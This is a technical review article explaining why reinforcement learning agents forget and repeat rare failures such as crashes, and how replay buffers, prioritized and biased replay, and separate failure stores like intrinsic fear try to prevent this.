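# Episodic memory and replay of failures in reinforcement learning agents

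## Why learning agents repeat failures they have already had

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. It finds out that an action is bad mostly by taking it, so its training includes accidents, such as a simulated car crashing or a walking robot falling over. Agents built on neural networks often learn to avoid an accident and then repeat it later in the same training run, in some experiments thousands of times. Researchers have responded by storing failures separately, replaying them more often, or letting the agent look them up before it acts. These methods build on two older ideas, experience replay and episodic memory, and on a particular explanation of why agents repeat accidents.

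### The agent, its value estimates and its memory

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. These four items make up one transition. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state, and an episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until success, a time limit or an accident ends it. A failure state is a state that the agent should never enter, such as a crash or a fall; some authors call it a catastrophe. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

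$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard way of learning from this quantity. The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent with a correct Q-function for the best policy could simply take the action with the highest value, which is what the literature means by a greedy policy. Q-learning estimates the function from experience. For each transition it computes a target,

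$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards it. When the transition ends the episode there is no next action, and the target is the reward alone. Most targets therefore rest on another estimate. The information that a crash is bad enters at a single transition, the last one before the crash, and spreads backwards through the estimates one step at a time.

In a small problem the agent can keep $Q$ as a table with one cell for each state-action pair, but larger problems have too many states for a table. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. The network can estimate values for states the agent has never visited, because the same weights produce the values of all states.

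DQN stores each transition in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches drawn from it. *Replay in Deep Learning*, a 2021 review, traces the technique to work by Long-Ji Lin in 1992 and says it serves to break up the correlation between successive experiences and to let the agent keep and replay experiences that it rarely meets. DQN's version serves the first purpose better than the second. It keeps only recent transitions and samples them uniformly, so a rare transition is no more likely to be drawn than any other and is deleted once newer ones fill the buffer.

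An agent with a replay buffer uses stored experiences to retrain its network, and it consults only the network when choosing an action. An episodic memory instead lets the agent search particular past experiences at the moment of choice, looking for situations like the present one and what followed them. Ramani points out that network weights change too slowly to hold single experiences, which is the usual argument for having an episodic memory. The record of a crash in a replay buffer protects the agent only while training on it keeps shaping the weights. In an episodic memory, that record can affect a decision for as long as it is stored and the search finds it.

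### How success removes the evidence

Much of the work on failure memory starts from the diagnosis in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016, revised 2018). A new driving agent crashes often, and its replay buffer fills with crashes. Training on them lowers the value estimates around the failure state, so the policy learns to avoid it. The agent then seldom crashes, so few new crashes replace the old ones as they leave the buffer, and training continues on batches of almost entirely safe driving. Each update changes weights that also determine the values near the failure state, and almost nothing in the data corrects those values. Eventually the estimate for a dangerous action rises above the estimate for the safe one, and the greedy policy takes the dangerous action. The agent crashes again, which refills the buffer with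 crashes and restarts the cycle.

The general term for the loss in the middle of this cycle is catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, define it as a failure of stability, in which new experience overwrites old. The shift in data usually happens because someone gives the network a new task, but in Lipton and colleagues' account, the agent causes it by improving.

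As an agent improves, failures become rare in its replay buffer. Suppose that a first-in-first-out buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions and that the agent now crashes once per 100,000 steps. The buffer then contains about 10 crashes, and about one batch of 32 in 3,100 includes one. In the DQN set-up that Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) examined in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, the agent draws each stored transition, crashes included, eight times on average before the buffer discards it. With batches of 32, that means one update every four steps, so about 12,500 steps pass between batches that contain a crash. If the agent improves by another factor of ten, the buffer holds about one crash, and about one batch in 31,000 includes it.

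Lipton and colleagues argue that keeping all past experience and sampling it uniformly does not prevent the problem, because the states that a good policy avoids still shrink to a vanishing share of the data. An agent that crashed 1,000 times in its first million steps and never since would, after 100 million steps, have one crash per 100,000 stored transitions, the same proportion as in the example above. The unlimited buffer delays the dilution and keeps the records, which a later method can sample more selectively.

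They also argue that a large negative reward for failing does not help. The penalty makes the correction bigger when a batch contains a crash, but it has no effect in the thousands of batches without one. They base both claims on reasoning about the mechanism and do not test either in a separate experiment. Some DQN agents also clip every reward to the range from −1 to +1 to keep training stable, so a crash cannot count for more than an ordinary lost point.

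A tabular agent escapes all this. Its update for a transition is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the update touches one cell. If the agent never again visits the edge of a cliff, the low value in that cell stays exactly where the last fall left it. Such an agent may still fall when it explores at random, which most Q-learning agents do on a small fraction of steps, but it will not come to prefer the fall because it has spent a long time elsewhere.

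### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

To show that the problem does not need a complicated world, Lipton and colleagues built a task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, the player's position, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. There are two actions, left and right. Each moves the player by 0.01 in its direction, and the environment adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01:

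$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta, \qquad a_t \in \{-1,+1\}, \quad \eta \sim N(0,\,0.01^2).$$

The reward at each step equals the player's position. A move that would take the player above 1 or below 0 is a fall, which ends the episode with a return of 0.

The solution is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The noise determines how close to the edge the threshold can be. At 0.99, a step to the right ends in a fall half the time, and even a step to the left does about once in 44 tries. An agent that turned back at 0.9 would almost never fall and would still earn around nine tenths of the maximum reward at every step.

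DQN quickly finds a near-optimal threshold policy, but as training continues it alternates between that policy and one that moves right in every state. Under the second policy, a player who starts in the middle of the hill walks off the edge after about 50 steps. In all the runs that Lipton and colleagues report, the number of falls per step soon levelled off and did not decline with further training. The reward may explain why the agent errs to the right. Further right is better everywhere on the hill except in a strip a few hundredths wide at the edge, where the value drops steeply. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering around 0.9 is worth about 90, while the last step before a fall is worth at most 1. A network that no longer trains on that strip is likely to extend the upward slope across it, because its remaining data show only the upward trend.

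The other toy problem, Cart-Pole, is a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes the cart left or right with fixed force and receives a reward of 1 for each step without a failure. It can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can leave either end of the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the plain DQN again converged to a constant rate of failure, typically with 4,000 to 5,000 failures in a run.

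Both experiments used small networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They establish that the failures recur, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Some colleagues suspected off-policy learning, which means training on data from a policy other than the current one. For the 2018 revision, Lipton and colleagues therefore added a variant called expected SARSA, whose targets follow the agent's current policy, but it did not fix the problem. Instability from the way the targets are computed is harder to rule out. When a network supplies the targets for its own training, its estimates can oscillate or diverge even on good data. The usual DQN guards against this by computing targets from a frozen copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 updates or so. The algorithm in the 2016 version has no such copy, so some of the swinging in Adventure Seeker may come from this instability, with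 forgetting responsible for the rest.

### Testing the explanation

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating the cause, using the Atari game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which has no significance in the ordinary game. For one group of agents, the penalty for each catastrophe was 46 points larger than the best score the agents ever achieved, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. These agents soon learned to avoid the bottom most of the time, but their catastrophe rate then levelled off above zero. This result supports Lipton and colleagues, who did not run an experiment on large penalties themselves.

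Saunders and colleagues then asked whether the remaining catastrophes came from chance or from learning. Their agent had mastered Pong under an overseer that blocked each catastrophic action and penalised the agent for attempting it. The overseer was first a human and later a classifier trained to imitate the human. The agent used A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and has no replay buffer. The researchers counted attempts at catastrophic actions with random action choice on and off, and with learning on and off.

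| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Stopping the learning reduced the agent's attempts at the catastrophic action, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not. While the agent kept learning, the probability of that action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent has to cause a catastrophe from time to time in order to relearn how bad it is. The result is good evidence that continued updates bring the failures back. It is weaker evidence that the agent forgets because catastrophes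 become rare, since a learning rate of zero also stops every other side effect of training. The agent is also an extreme case, because it has no replay buffer and trains only on what it has just done.

Updating an agent's estimates in one place can damage its estimates in another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a DQN in two unconnected 20-by-20 grid rooms, where the best policy in one room is the reverse of the best policy in the other. The agent always knows which room it is in. A third of the way through training, they moved it from room one to room two, and its performance in room one collapsed. A linear Q-learner with tile coding, a fixed representation that gives the two rooms entirely separate features, lost no performance in room one. This corrects a claim in the 2016 version of Lipton and colleagues' paper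 that agents with linear approximations suffer in the same way as those with deep networks. Whether linear agents do depends on how much safe and dangerous states share weights.

Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the damage. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the target and the current estimate. An update from weights $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ interferes at a given state and action if

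$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(\theta_{t+1}) \mid s,a]^2 - \mathbb{E}[\delta(\theta_t) \mid s,a]^2 > 0,$$

in other words if the estimate there has become less accurate. They average this quantity over stored experience and find that high values go with unstable performance. The average is a poor alarm for rare failures, though. If crashes make up one transition in 100,000, an update can ruin the estimate beside the crash and hardly move the score.

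Interference also occurs within a single task. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, found that learning one segment of a game often raises prediction errors in others, and that agents plateau because training on later segments degrades the policy that got them there. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) reports that agents can also lose skills they rarely use. Agents that began from human demonstrations and then trained by reinforcement got better at the early sub-tasks, which they met constantly, and much worse at the later ones, which they seldom reached, even though the later ones carried far higher rewards.

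The most serious complication is what Schaul and colleagues call policy churn, the rapid change in greedy actions during training. They found that in a typical DQN on Atari, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of all states. When they had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. The churn persisted when they fixed the data distribution and also when they replaced the self-generated targets with observed returns, so neither changing data nor changing targets can be its main source. It fell sharply only when they switched from a deep network to a linear one. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses the same effect in value estimates, which shift after each batch even for states that were not in it.

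Churn competes with the forgetting account in one respect, because it makes policies unstable even when the data does not shift. For failures, though, the two explanations mostly complement each other. Churn keeps disturbing the policy, and the agent's own success removes the data that would correct it. In the buffer example, 3,100 updates pass between batches that contain a crash. At a rate of 10% per update, the greedy action in an average state would change about 300 times between those batches. It changes less often in states where one action is clearly better than the rest, because a small error cannot reverse a large difference in value. The edge of a cliff should be such a state, as long as the network still represents the cliff.

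Results from continual learning, where an agent faces one task after another, are more favourable to replay. Rolnick and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting across tasks with CLEAR, which mixes replayed with fresh experience and keeps the network close to its earlier outputs on the replayed states. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on a series of simulated parking manoeuvres. PPO, a widely used method that learns only from fresh data, forgot the first manoeuvre soon after the switch to the second at 500,000 steps. SAC, which trains from a replay buffer, kept its performance for as long as the buffer held enough samples of the old manoeuvre. Replay therefore protects old knowledge in proportion to how much of the old data survives. A task that filled the buffer for half a million steps leaves plenty of data, but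 a crash that happens once in 100,000 steps leaves only ten transitions.

Since about 2022, loss of plasticity has drawn attention as a different explanation for late breakdowns in training. *AltNet* (2025) uses a working definition in which a network has lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network's. Unlike forgetting, which is the loss of something already learned, loss of plasticity is a loss of the ability to learn. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that many measurements correlate with it but nobody has clearly identified the mechanism.

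Loss of plasticity can cause failures that outwardly look much like forgetting. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. They counted a policy collapse whenever the return per episode fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. PPO with the standard Adam optimiser reached a high peak and later collapsed to a mean return below zero. When a fall of 4,000 was enough to count, more than 40% of its runs collapsed. The share of nearly inactive units in its network rose over the run, and faster after 200 to 300 million steps, about when the returns began to fall. Their remedy stores no failures, but pulls little-used units part of the way back towards their initial values. None of the 15 runs with it collapsed.

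Plasticity loss does not explain every breakdown either. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added controlled noise to three simulated control tasks and found that in the hardest settings the main problem was instability in the value updates. Plasticity loss also does not fit the two cases of repeated failure described above, because a network that had lost the ability to learn could not recover as these agents do. The DQN in Adventure Seeker repeatedly recovers its threshold policy, and the Pong agent's probability of a catastrophic action drops back to one in a billion after each rise.

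## Keeping rare failures in the buffer and replaying them more often

If failures disappear from an agent's training data as it improves, the agent can delete safe transitions from its replay buffer before it deletes failures, and it can sample failures more often than their share of the buffer. The idea of repeating rare experiences is as old as replay itself. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) tested replay as one of three ways to speed up two slow learning methods.

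### Which transitions to delete

*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared four deletion rules on a simulated car that learned to handle one kind of road junction after another. The agent had a small first-in-first-out buffer, so that it trained on all new experience, and a long-term store of limited size. Each rule scored every transition in a different way, and once the store was full the agent discarded the lowest-scoring one.

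| Rule | Score of a transition | What should happen to a rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Size of the network's prediction error | Stays while the network predicts it badly |
| Reward | Absolute value of the return that followed | Stays if the penalty is large |
| Distribution matching | A random number | Stays in proportion to how often failures have occurred |
| Coverage | Higher the fewer similar transitions are in the store | Stays if it lies far from ordinary experience |

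The car chose only when to go and how long to wait. It trained on 10,000 transitions at each of five junctions in a fixed order. Isele and Cosgun regularly tested it on all five and counted both collisions and timeouts as failures. The car kept its earlier skills with an unlimited buffer but lost them with only a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 transitions. For example, its success rate fell at all the single-lane junctions when it began training on a six-lane crossing. Distribution matching and coverage prevented this forgetting and performed nearly as well as the unlimited buffer, but surprise and reward did not.

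Selecting memories by surprise or reward fails, even though these seem the most natural rules for remembering accidents. Isele and Cosgun suggest that a large prediction error marks something the network has not yet learned. A buffer full of large errors therefore contains few examples of what the network already knows and could forget. The reward rule keeps the transitions with the largest returns and drops the steps from which the agent could learn which earlier actions mattered. In a crash, it would tend to keep the impact but drop the steps leading up to it.

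The distribution-matching rule is a form of reservoir sampling. Each transition keeps the random number it received on arrival, so after $t$ steps a store $B$ of size $|B|$ contains any given transition, old or new, with the same probability:

$$P(e_i \in B) = \min\left(1, \frac{|B|}{t}\right).$$

The store is therefore a fair sample of the agent's whole history. The agent in the earlier example crashed 1,000 times in its first million steps and never again. After 100 million steps, a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000,000 transitions contains no crashes, while a reservoir of the same size contains about 10. After a billion steps, the reservoir contains about one crash on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Reservoir sampling greatly slows the loss of old failures but does not stop it, and no later change in sampling can recover a deleted transition.

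Coverage should do better here, because its score does not depend on how often an event occurs. Isele and Cosgun tested this by training the car for 2,000 steps on a right turn and then for 25,000 on the six-lane crossing. The two rules did about equally well on the crossing, but the car with the coverage rule retained the right turn better, since its store held more right-turn transitions. They note that this could also help preserve rare failure states, though they did not test it on any. The right turn made up 7% of the car's experience, a far larger share than a crash that happens once in 100,000 steps.

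Coverage also needs a sensible measure of distance between transitions. Most measures would treat a car just short of a barrier and a car touching it as near neighbours, so the rule could discard the crash as a duplicate of a near miss. Isele and Cosgun blame the distance measure for coverage's relatively poor performance on a digit-recognition task they added. In *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016) had proposed a similar rule that overwrites the buffer in a way that keeps it diverse, but they later judged that the density calculations took too much computation for anything except small problems.

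The same group had earlier trained a robot controller in simulation and on real hardware, in *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2015). They identified negative experiences, which are far from what a good policy would do, as especially important. They also showed that training on too narrow a range of states and actions can make the method fail.

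Their follow-up, *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018), shows such a breakdown in detail. A motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth to bring it upright, then balance it there. The agent explores less and less over the first 500 episodes, and its first-in-first-out buffer holds the latest 50 episodes. In one run, the policy could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes. By episode 390 it had refined its preferred direction and lost the other. The preferred direction then changed several times in quick succession, which took the agent into states where its value estimates were out of date, and by episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum. A reservoir buffer of the same size did as well as a buffer that kept every transition, although it held only about a sixtieth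 of them.

A second task in the same paper, in which the agent positions a steel ball with four electromagnets whose pull varies sharply with the ball's position, gave the opposite result. A small first-in-first-out buffer, which keeps only recent transitions, beat every other rule, apparently because it let the network be most accurate in the places where the ball actually went. When the agent had to decide 200 times a second instead of 50, this buffer went from best to worst. Training a network to stay accurate about past failures may therefore make it less accurate about its present work, so whether to keep old and diverse experience depends on the task.

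De Bruin and colleagues also identify a risk in deleting transitions by prediction error. The agent can overwrite transitions from regions where the network predicts well, and it cannot recover them if the predictions later get worse. Transitions from a crash that the agent has learned to predict could be lost this way. The risk did not always matter, because on six simulated robot tasks without noise, the error-based rule was at or near the top for peak performance at suitable buffer sizes. But those experiments, like the ones with the pendulum and the ball, measured reward. Neither they nor Isele and Cosgun's experiments counted accidents during learning, so they only indirectly support keeping old failures.

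### Drawing transitions by their prediction error

Retention alone leaves the arithmetic of dilution as it was. Ten crashes in a buffer of a million still enter about one batch in 3,100 if the agent samples uniformly. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, an earlier team than the one that studied policy churn, left the contents of the buffer alone and changed the odds of drawing each transition. In their scheme, transition $i$ has a priority $p_i$, and the agent draws it with probability

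$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the priorities affect sampling, and $\alpha = 0$ gives uniform sampling. In the proportional version, $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between target and estimate when the agent last trained on the transition, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every probability above zero. A rank-based version sorts the buffer by $|\delta_i|$ and sets $p_i$ to one divided by the rank, which makes it insensitive to outliers. New transitions have no known error, so they enter at the highest priority and the agent is likely to train on them soon.

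The results made prioritized replay a standard component of later agents. It improved DQN's score in 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the median score from 48% to 106% of a human player's. Added to Double DQN, a stronger variant, it roughly doubled the speed of learning. But Schaul and colleagues had rare successes in mind, rather than rare failures. Their motivating example, the Blind Cliffwalk, is a row of $n$ states in which one action leads forward and the other ends the episode. Random play reaches the reward at the far end with a probability of $2^{-n}$, so the buffer consists almost entirely of failures, and the agent needs to find the few successes among them. An agent that has learned to drive instead needs to find the few failures in a buffer of mostly successes.

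In principle, prioritizing examples by error works for rare failures as well as rare successes. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten digits in a standard recognition task, then trained a network on images sampled according to their errors. It performed nearly as well as a network trained with the scarce digits given 100 times the weight to correct for the known imbalance. Errors on rare examples shrink more slowly, so those examples continued to be sampled often. An agent should likewise keep replaying a recent crash for as long as it predicts the crash badly.

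Once the agent predicts a crash well, prioritized replay draws it less often than uniform sampling would. Suppose that a typical transition in the buffer has an error of 0.1, that a fresh crash has an error of 1, and that $\alpha$ is 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for the proportional version. The agent draws the crash $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as often as a typical transition. After some training, the error on the crash falls to 0.01, and the agent draws it a quarter as often as a typical transition. With ten such crashes in the buffer, about 12,400 batches then pass between those that contain one, compared with 3,100 under uniform sampling.

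The loss of priority matters because the priority does not rise again when the network forgets. The agent recomputes a transition's error only when it trains on that transition. Training on other transitions may raise the estimated value of driving off the cliff, but the stored transition keeps its low priority until the agent happens to draw it. As a possible fix, Schaul and colleagues mention a staleness bonus that raises a transition's priority the longer it goes without replay. They also considered giving better-than-expected outcomes more priority than worse-than-expected ones, because there are many more ways to do badly than to do well. That rule would favour failures even less, and their preliminary tests of it were inconclusive.

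One could object that an agent has no reason to keep replaying a lesson it has learned. A theory from neuroscience makes the objection precise. In *Prioritized Memory Access Explains Planning and Hippocampal Replay*, Mattar and Daw (2018) propose that the value of replaying a memory is the product of two quantities, gain and need. Gain is the improvement in expected return at the remembered state $s$ that comes from changing the policy there:

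$$\text{Gain} = \sum_a \big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big]\, Q_{\text{new}}(s,a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, before and after the update. Need is the number of times the agent can expect to visit $s$ in future, with later visits discounted. If an agent already avoids a dangerous place, replaying the danger leaves its policy as it was, so the gain is zero. The need is also small, because the agent does not expect to go there.

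Rats nevertheless replay such places. Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal Awake Replay in Fear Memory Retrieval*, gave rats mild shocks in one zone of a track and later put them back on it. As the rats avoided the zone, place cells, which are neurons that fire at particular locations, repeatedly fired in the order of the path from the rat's position to the shock zone. This could fit the theory if avoidance fades unless something refreshes it, as usually happens in a deep network. Once interference has shifted the policy towards the dangerous action, replaying the crash would shift it back, so the gain is large. But the agent would have to recompute the value of the old memory to detect that gain, and prioritized replay skips this step to save computation.

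### What extra replay does to the estimates

An agent can avoid the fall in priority by giving failures a fixed share of every batch, whatever their prediction error. Schaul and colleagues mention a similar agent for text-based games, which sorted its experience by positive and negative reward and replayed a fixed fraction of each. But such an agent trains on outcomes in proportions that don't match how often they actually occur.

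Suppose that a risky action pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, and that the episode then ends. Its true mean is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-50) = 0.49.$$

If the agent replays the crash in half of its updates for this action, its estimate settles instead at

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-50) = -24.5.$$

An agent with the correct estimate takes the risk over a sure reward of 0.3, while the agent with the biased estimate does not. Much less oversampling is enough to reverse the choice, because the estimate drops below 0.3 once crashes make up more than about 1.4% of the replayed outcomes, compared with their true share of 1%.

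Schaul and colleagues correct this bias with importance weights. They multiply each update by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer and $\beta = 1$ gives full correction. Let the buffer hold 100 outcomes of the risky action, one of them a crash. The agent draws the crash with probability 0.5, so its weight is $1/(100 \times 0.5) = 0.02$. The 99 good outcomes share the other half of the draws, which gives each of them a weight of 1.98. The weighted mean is

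$$0.5 \times 1.98 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.02 \times (-50) = 0.49,$$

and the corrected agent takes the risk again.

With full correction, the agent trains on the crash 50 times as often, but each update is scaled down to a fiftieth. This removes the extra caution, though more frequent replay may still help a network that forgets, because frequent small updates leave less time for an estimate to drift than rare large ones. In practice, the correction starts out partial. Schaul and colleagues raise $\beta$ from 0.4 or 0.5 to 1 during training because, they argue, bias matters most near the end. This timing is awkward for a failure memory, because the correction reaches full strength when failures have become rarest.

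This bias arises only if the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. If an action always leads off the cliff, its target depends only on that fall, so replaying the record more often does not distort the target. De Bruin and colleagues therefore argue that an agent can change its sampling without correction as long as the samples still accurately represent the environment's transitions and rewards. This is hard to judge from prediction errors. A transition can have a large error because the network is still inaccurate there, in which case extra replay helps, or because the outcome was a fluke, in which case extra replay distorts the target.

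They tested the difference by adding noise to the sensors and motors in their two control tasks. Prioritized replay selected noisier transitions and did consistently worse than uniform sampling. Importance weights recovered some of the lost performance with a first-in-first-out buffer but did not make the method clearly better than uniform sampling.

They also tried weights that correct for retention and sampling together. A transition's weight shrinks with each replay, according to how likely the agent would have been to replay it that often from an ordinary buffer. If an ordinary buffer would typically replay a transition eight times, its weight at the twentieth replay is about one four-thousandth of its weight at the first. Combined with a reservoir, this correction badly damaged performance on the pendulum, because it cancelled the repeated training on old, diverse experience that had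 kept the agent stable. It would also cancel the repeated training on a crash that an agent replays many times to avoid forgetting it.

### Using the bias on purpose

An engineer who wants a cautious agent may prefer the uncorrected estimate. In the example above, replaying the crash half the time has the same effect as leaving the sampling alone and raising the penalty from 50 to about 2,550. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, developed this into a method for tabular Q-learning. At each iteration the agent replays a stored transition with probability $v$, and otherwise acts in the environment and learns from the result. Their rule makes the probability of replaying a transition the product of three factors:

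$$w_t(s,a,s',r) = \frac{\mathrm{var}_t(r(s,a))}{\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}\mathrm{var}_t(r(\bar s,\bar a))} \cdot \frac{e^{-\beta r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-\beta r'}} \cdot \frac{1}{|L_t(s,a,r)|}.$$

The first factor selects a state-action pair in proportion to the variance of the immediate rewards the agent has seen there. The second selects one of those rewards and favours the lowest, with a strength set by $\beta$, which is unrelated to the exponent in the importance weights. The third spreads the probability evenly over the next states $L_t(s,a,r)$ that have followed that reward. With $\beta = 5$, the value used in the experiments, a reward of −50 outweighs a reward of +1 by a factor of $e^{255}$, so the agent in effect replays only the worst outcome it has had from that pair.

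Szlak and Shamir prove that Q-learning still converges under a rule that replays rare failures more often, if the replay probabilities converge, the learning rate shrinks in the usual way, and the agent keeps trying every action while becoming greedy in the limit. It converges to the values of an altered problem, in which bad outcomes of volatile actions are more likely than they really are.

Their safety result gives a condition under which this alteration changes the agent's choice. In the simple case where the episode ends after the action, the agent abandons the action $a$ that would otherwise be best for a less volatile alternative $b$ if

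$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) < v\,\big(R(s,a) - r_{\min}\big),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the mean reward of $a$ and $r_{\min}$ the lowest possible reward. The general theorem adds terms for later rewards. In the example with the sure 0.3, the left side is 0.19 and, with $v = 0.5$, the right side is about 25, so the agent plays safe. The guarantee holds only in a limit, however, in which the single pair $(s,a)$ accounts for nearly all the reward variance in the problem.

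The altered values also depend on a questionable simplification. The formula blends real and replayed outcomes in the ratio $1-v$ to $v$, however often the agent takes the action. An agent that has learned to avoid a risky action seldom takes it again, so nearly all further updates for that action would come from replay, and its estimated value should fall towards the worst case. This errs on the side of caution, but it makes the degree of caution harder to set than the formula suggests.

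Szlak and Shamir tested the rule in two small grid worlds with $v = 0.5$ and 50,000 episodes of training. In one, the short route to the goal crosses cells that give a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Ordinary Q-learning takes that route, since each step on these cells is worth 20 on average, and the agent with biased replay walks round it. The other is a version of the textbook cliff-walk problem. Each move fails with probability 0.1 and sends the agent in a random direction. The reward is −12 for a fall, −1 for an ordinary step and +10 for reaching the goal. Q-learning walks along the edge, while the agent with biased replay keeps further away. In both worlds the variance is spread over several state-action pairs, so the experiments go somewhat beyond the theorem.

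They compared the rule with two older methods for cautious learning, each of which succeeded in only one of the worlds. One, which gives negative prediction errors more weight than positive ones, found the safe route past the volatile cells but failed on the cliff at every setting they tried, even with 500,000 episodes. Its agent either kept to the edge or jumped off at once. The other, which optimises for the worst case, stayed away from the cliff but walked straight through the volatile cells, because it guards against unlucky moves and only the rewards were random in that world.

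Szlak and Shamir show the final policies as arrows on a grid and give no count of falls during or after training. Their experiments show that biased replay can make an agent cautious, but they use a table, which does not forget. They therefore leave open the main problem for failure memory, which is whether biased replay can keep a neural network from forgetting failures. The rule might even do badly at this. An action that always ends in a crash has no variance in its reward, so the rule never replays it. This does no harm in a table, but a network needs to replay such failures to retain them.

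Hindsight relabelling also uses stored failures, but it does not teach the agent to avoid them. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced it for tasks in which the agent receives a goal, such as a spot to which a robot arm should push a puck, and a reward only for reaching it. When the puck stops somewhere else, the agent stores the episode a second time with that place as the goal. The copy is an example of success, which is useful because the next goal may well be there. But nobody will set a crash as the goal, and if a drive ends against a wall, the relabelled copy teaches the agent how to reach the wall. The original record stays in the buffer, but when the reward marks only success, the crash receives the same reward as stopping a metre short of the goal.

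### Oversampling catastrophes in a deep network

Lipton and colleagues tried oversampling in the setting where agents forget. Alongside their experiments on Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, they tested a DQN that sampled catastrophic states more often when updating its network, and they report that it did not improve on the plain DQN. They mention this result in a single remark, without giving failure counts or saying how strongly the variant favoured catastrophic states.

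The evidence is therefore thin, but there is a plausible reason for the result. Replaying a crash directly corrects only the estimate for the last action before it, and often the crash is already unavoidable by then. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues observed that a warning five moves before the fall comes too late for the agent to correct its course. At that point pushing either way leads to a fall, so the agent learns only that both actions are bad. The low value helps only if it reaches a state where the agent can still avoid the fall, which requires training on the transitions in between. A rule that favours catastrophic states does not replay those transitions more often, because they are not catastrophic themselves.

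Lipton and colleagues similarly conclude that the agent needs some notion of a danger zone around the failure. Their method records the states leading up to each failure in a store separate from the replay buffer. The null result could also have other explanations. If part of the instability in these small agents comes from how they compute their targets, extra crash data would not remove that part. Oversampling the last 20 transitions before each fall, in a DQN with a frozen target network, would help separate the two explanations.

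## Predicting danger from a separate store of failures

When an agent keeps its failures in the replay buffer, one network must both estimate reward across the whole task and retain the few places where the task ends badly. Lipton and colleagues split these jobs between two networks in a method they call intrinsic fear. The second network learns only to recognise states that tend to come before a failure. It trains on a separate store of such states, which the agent's later successes do not dilute. The agent still learns by Q-learning, but it receives less reward whenever the second network predicts failure.

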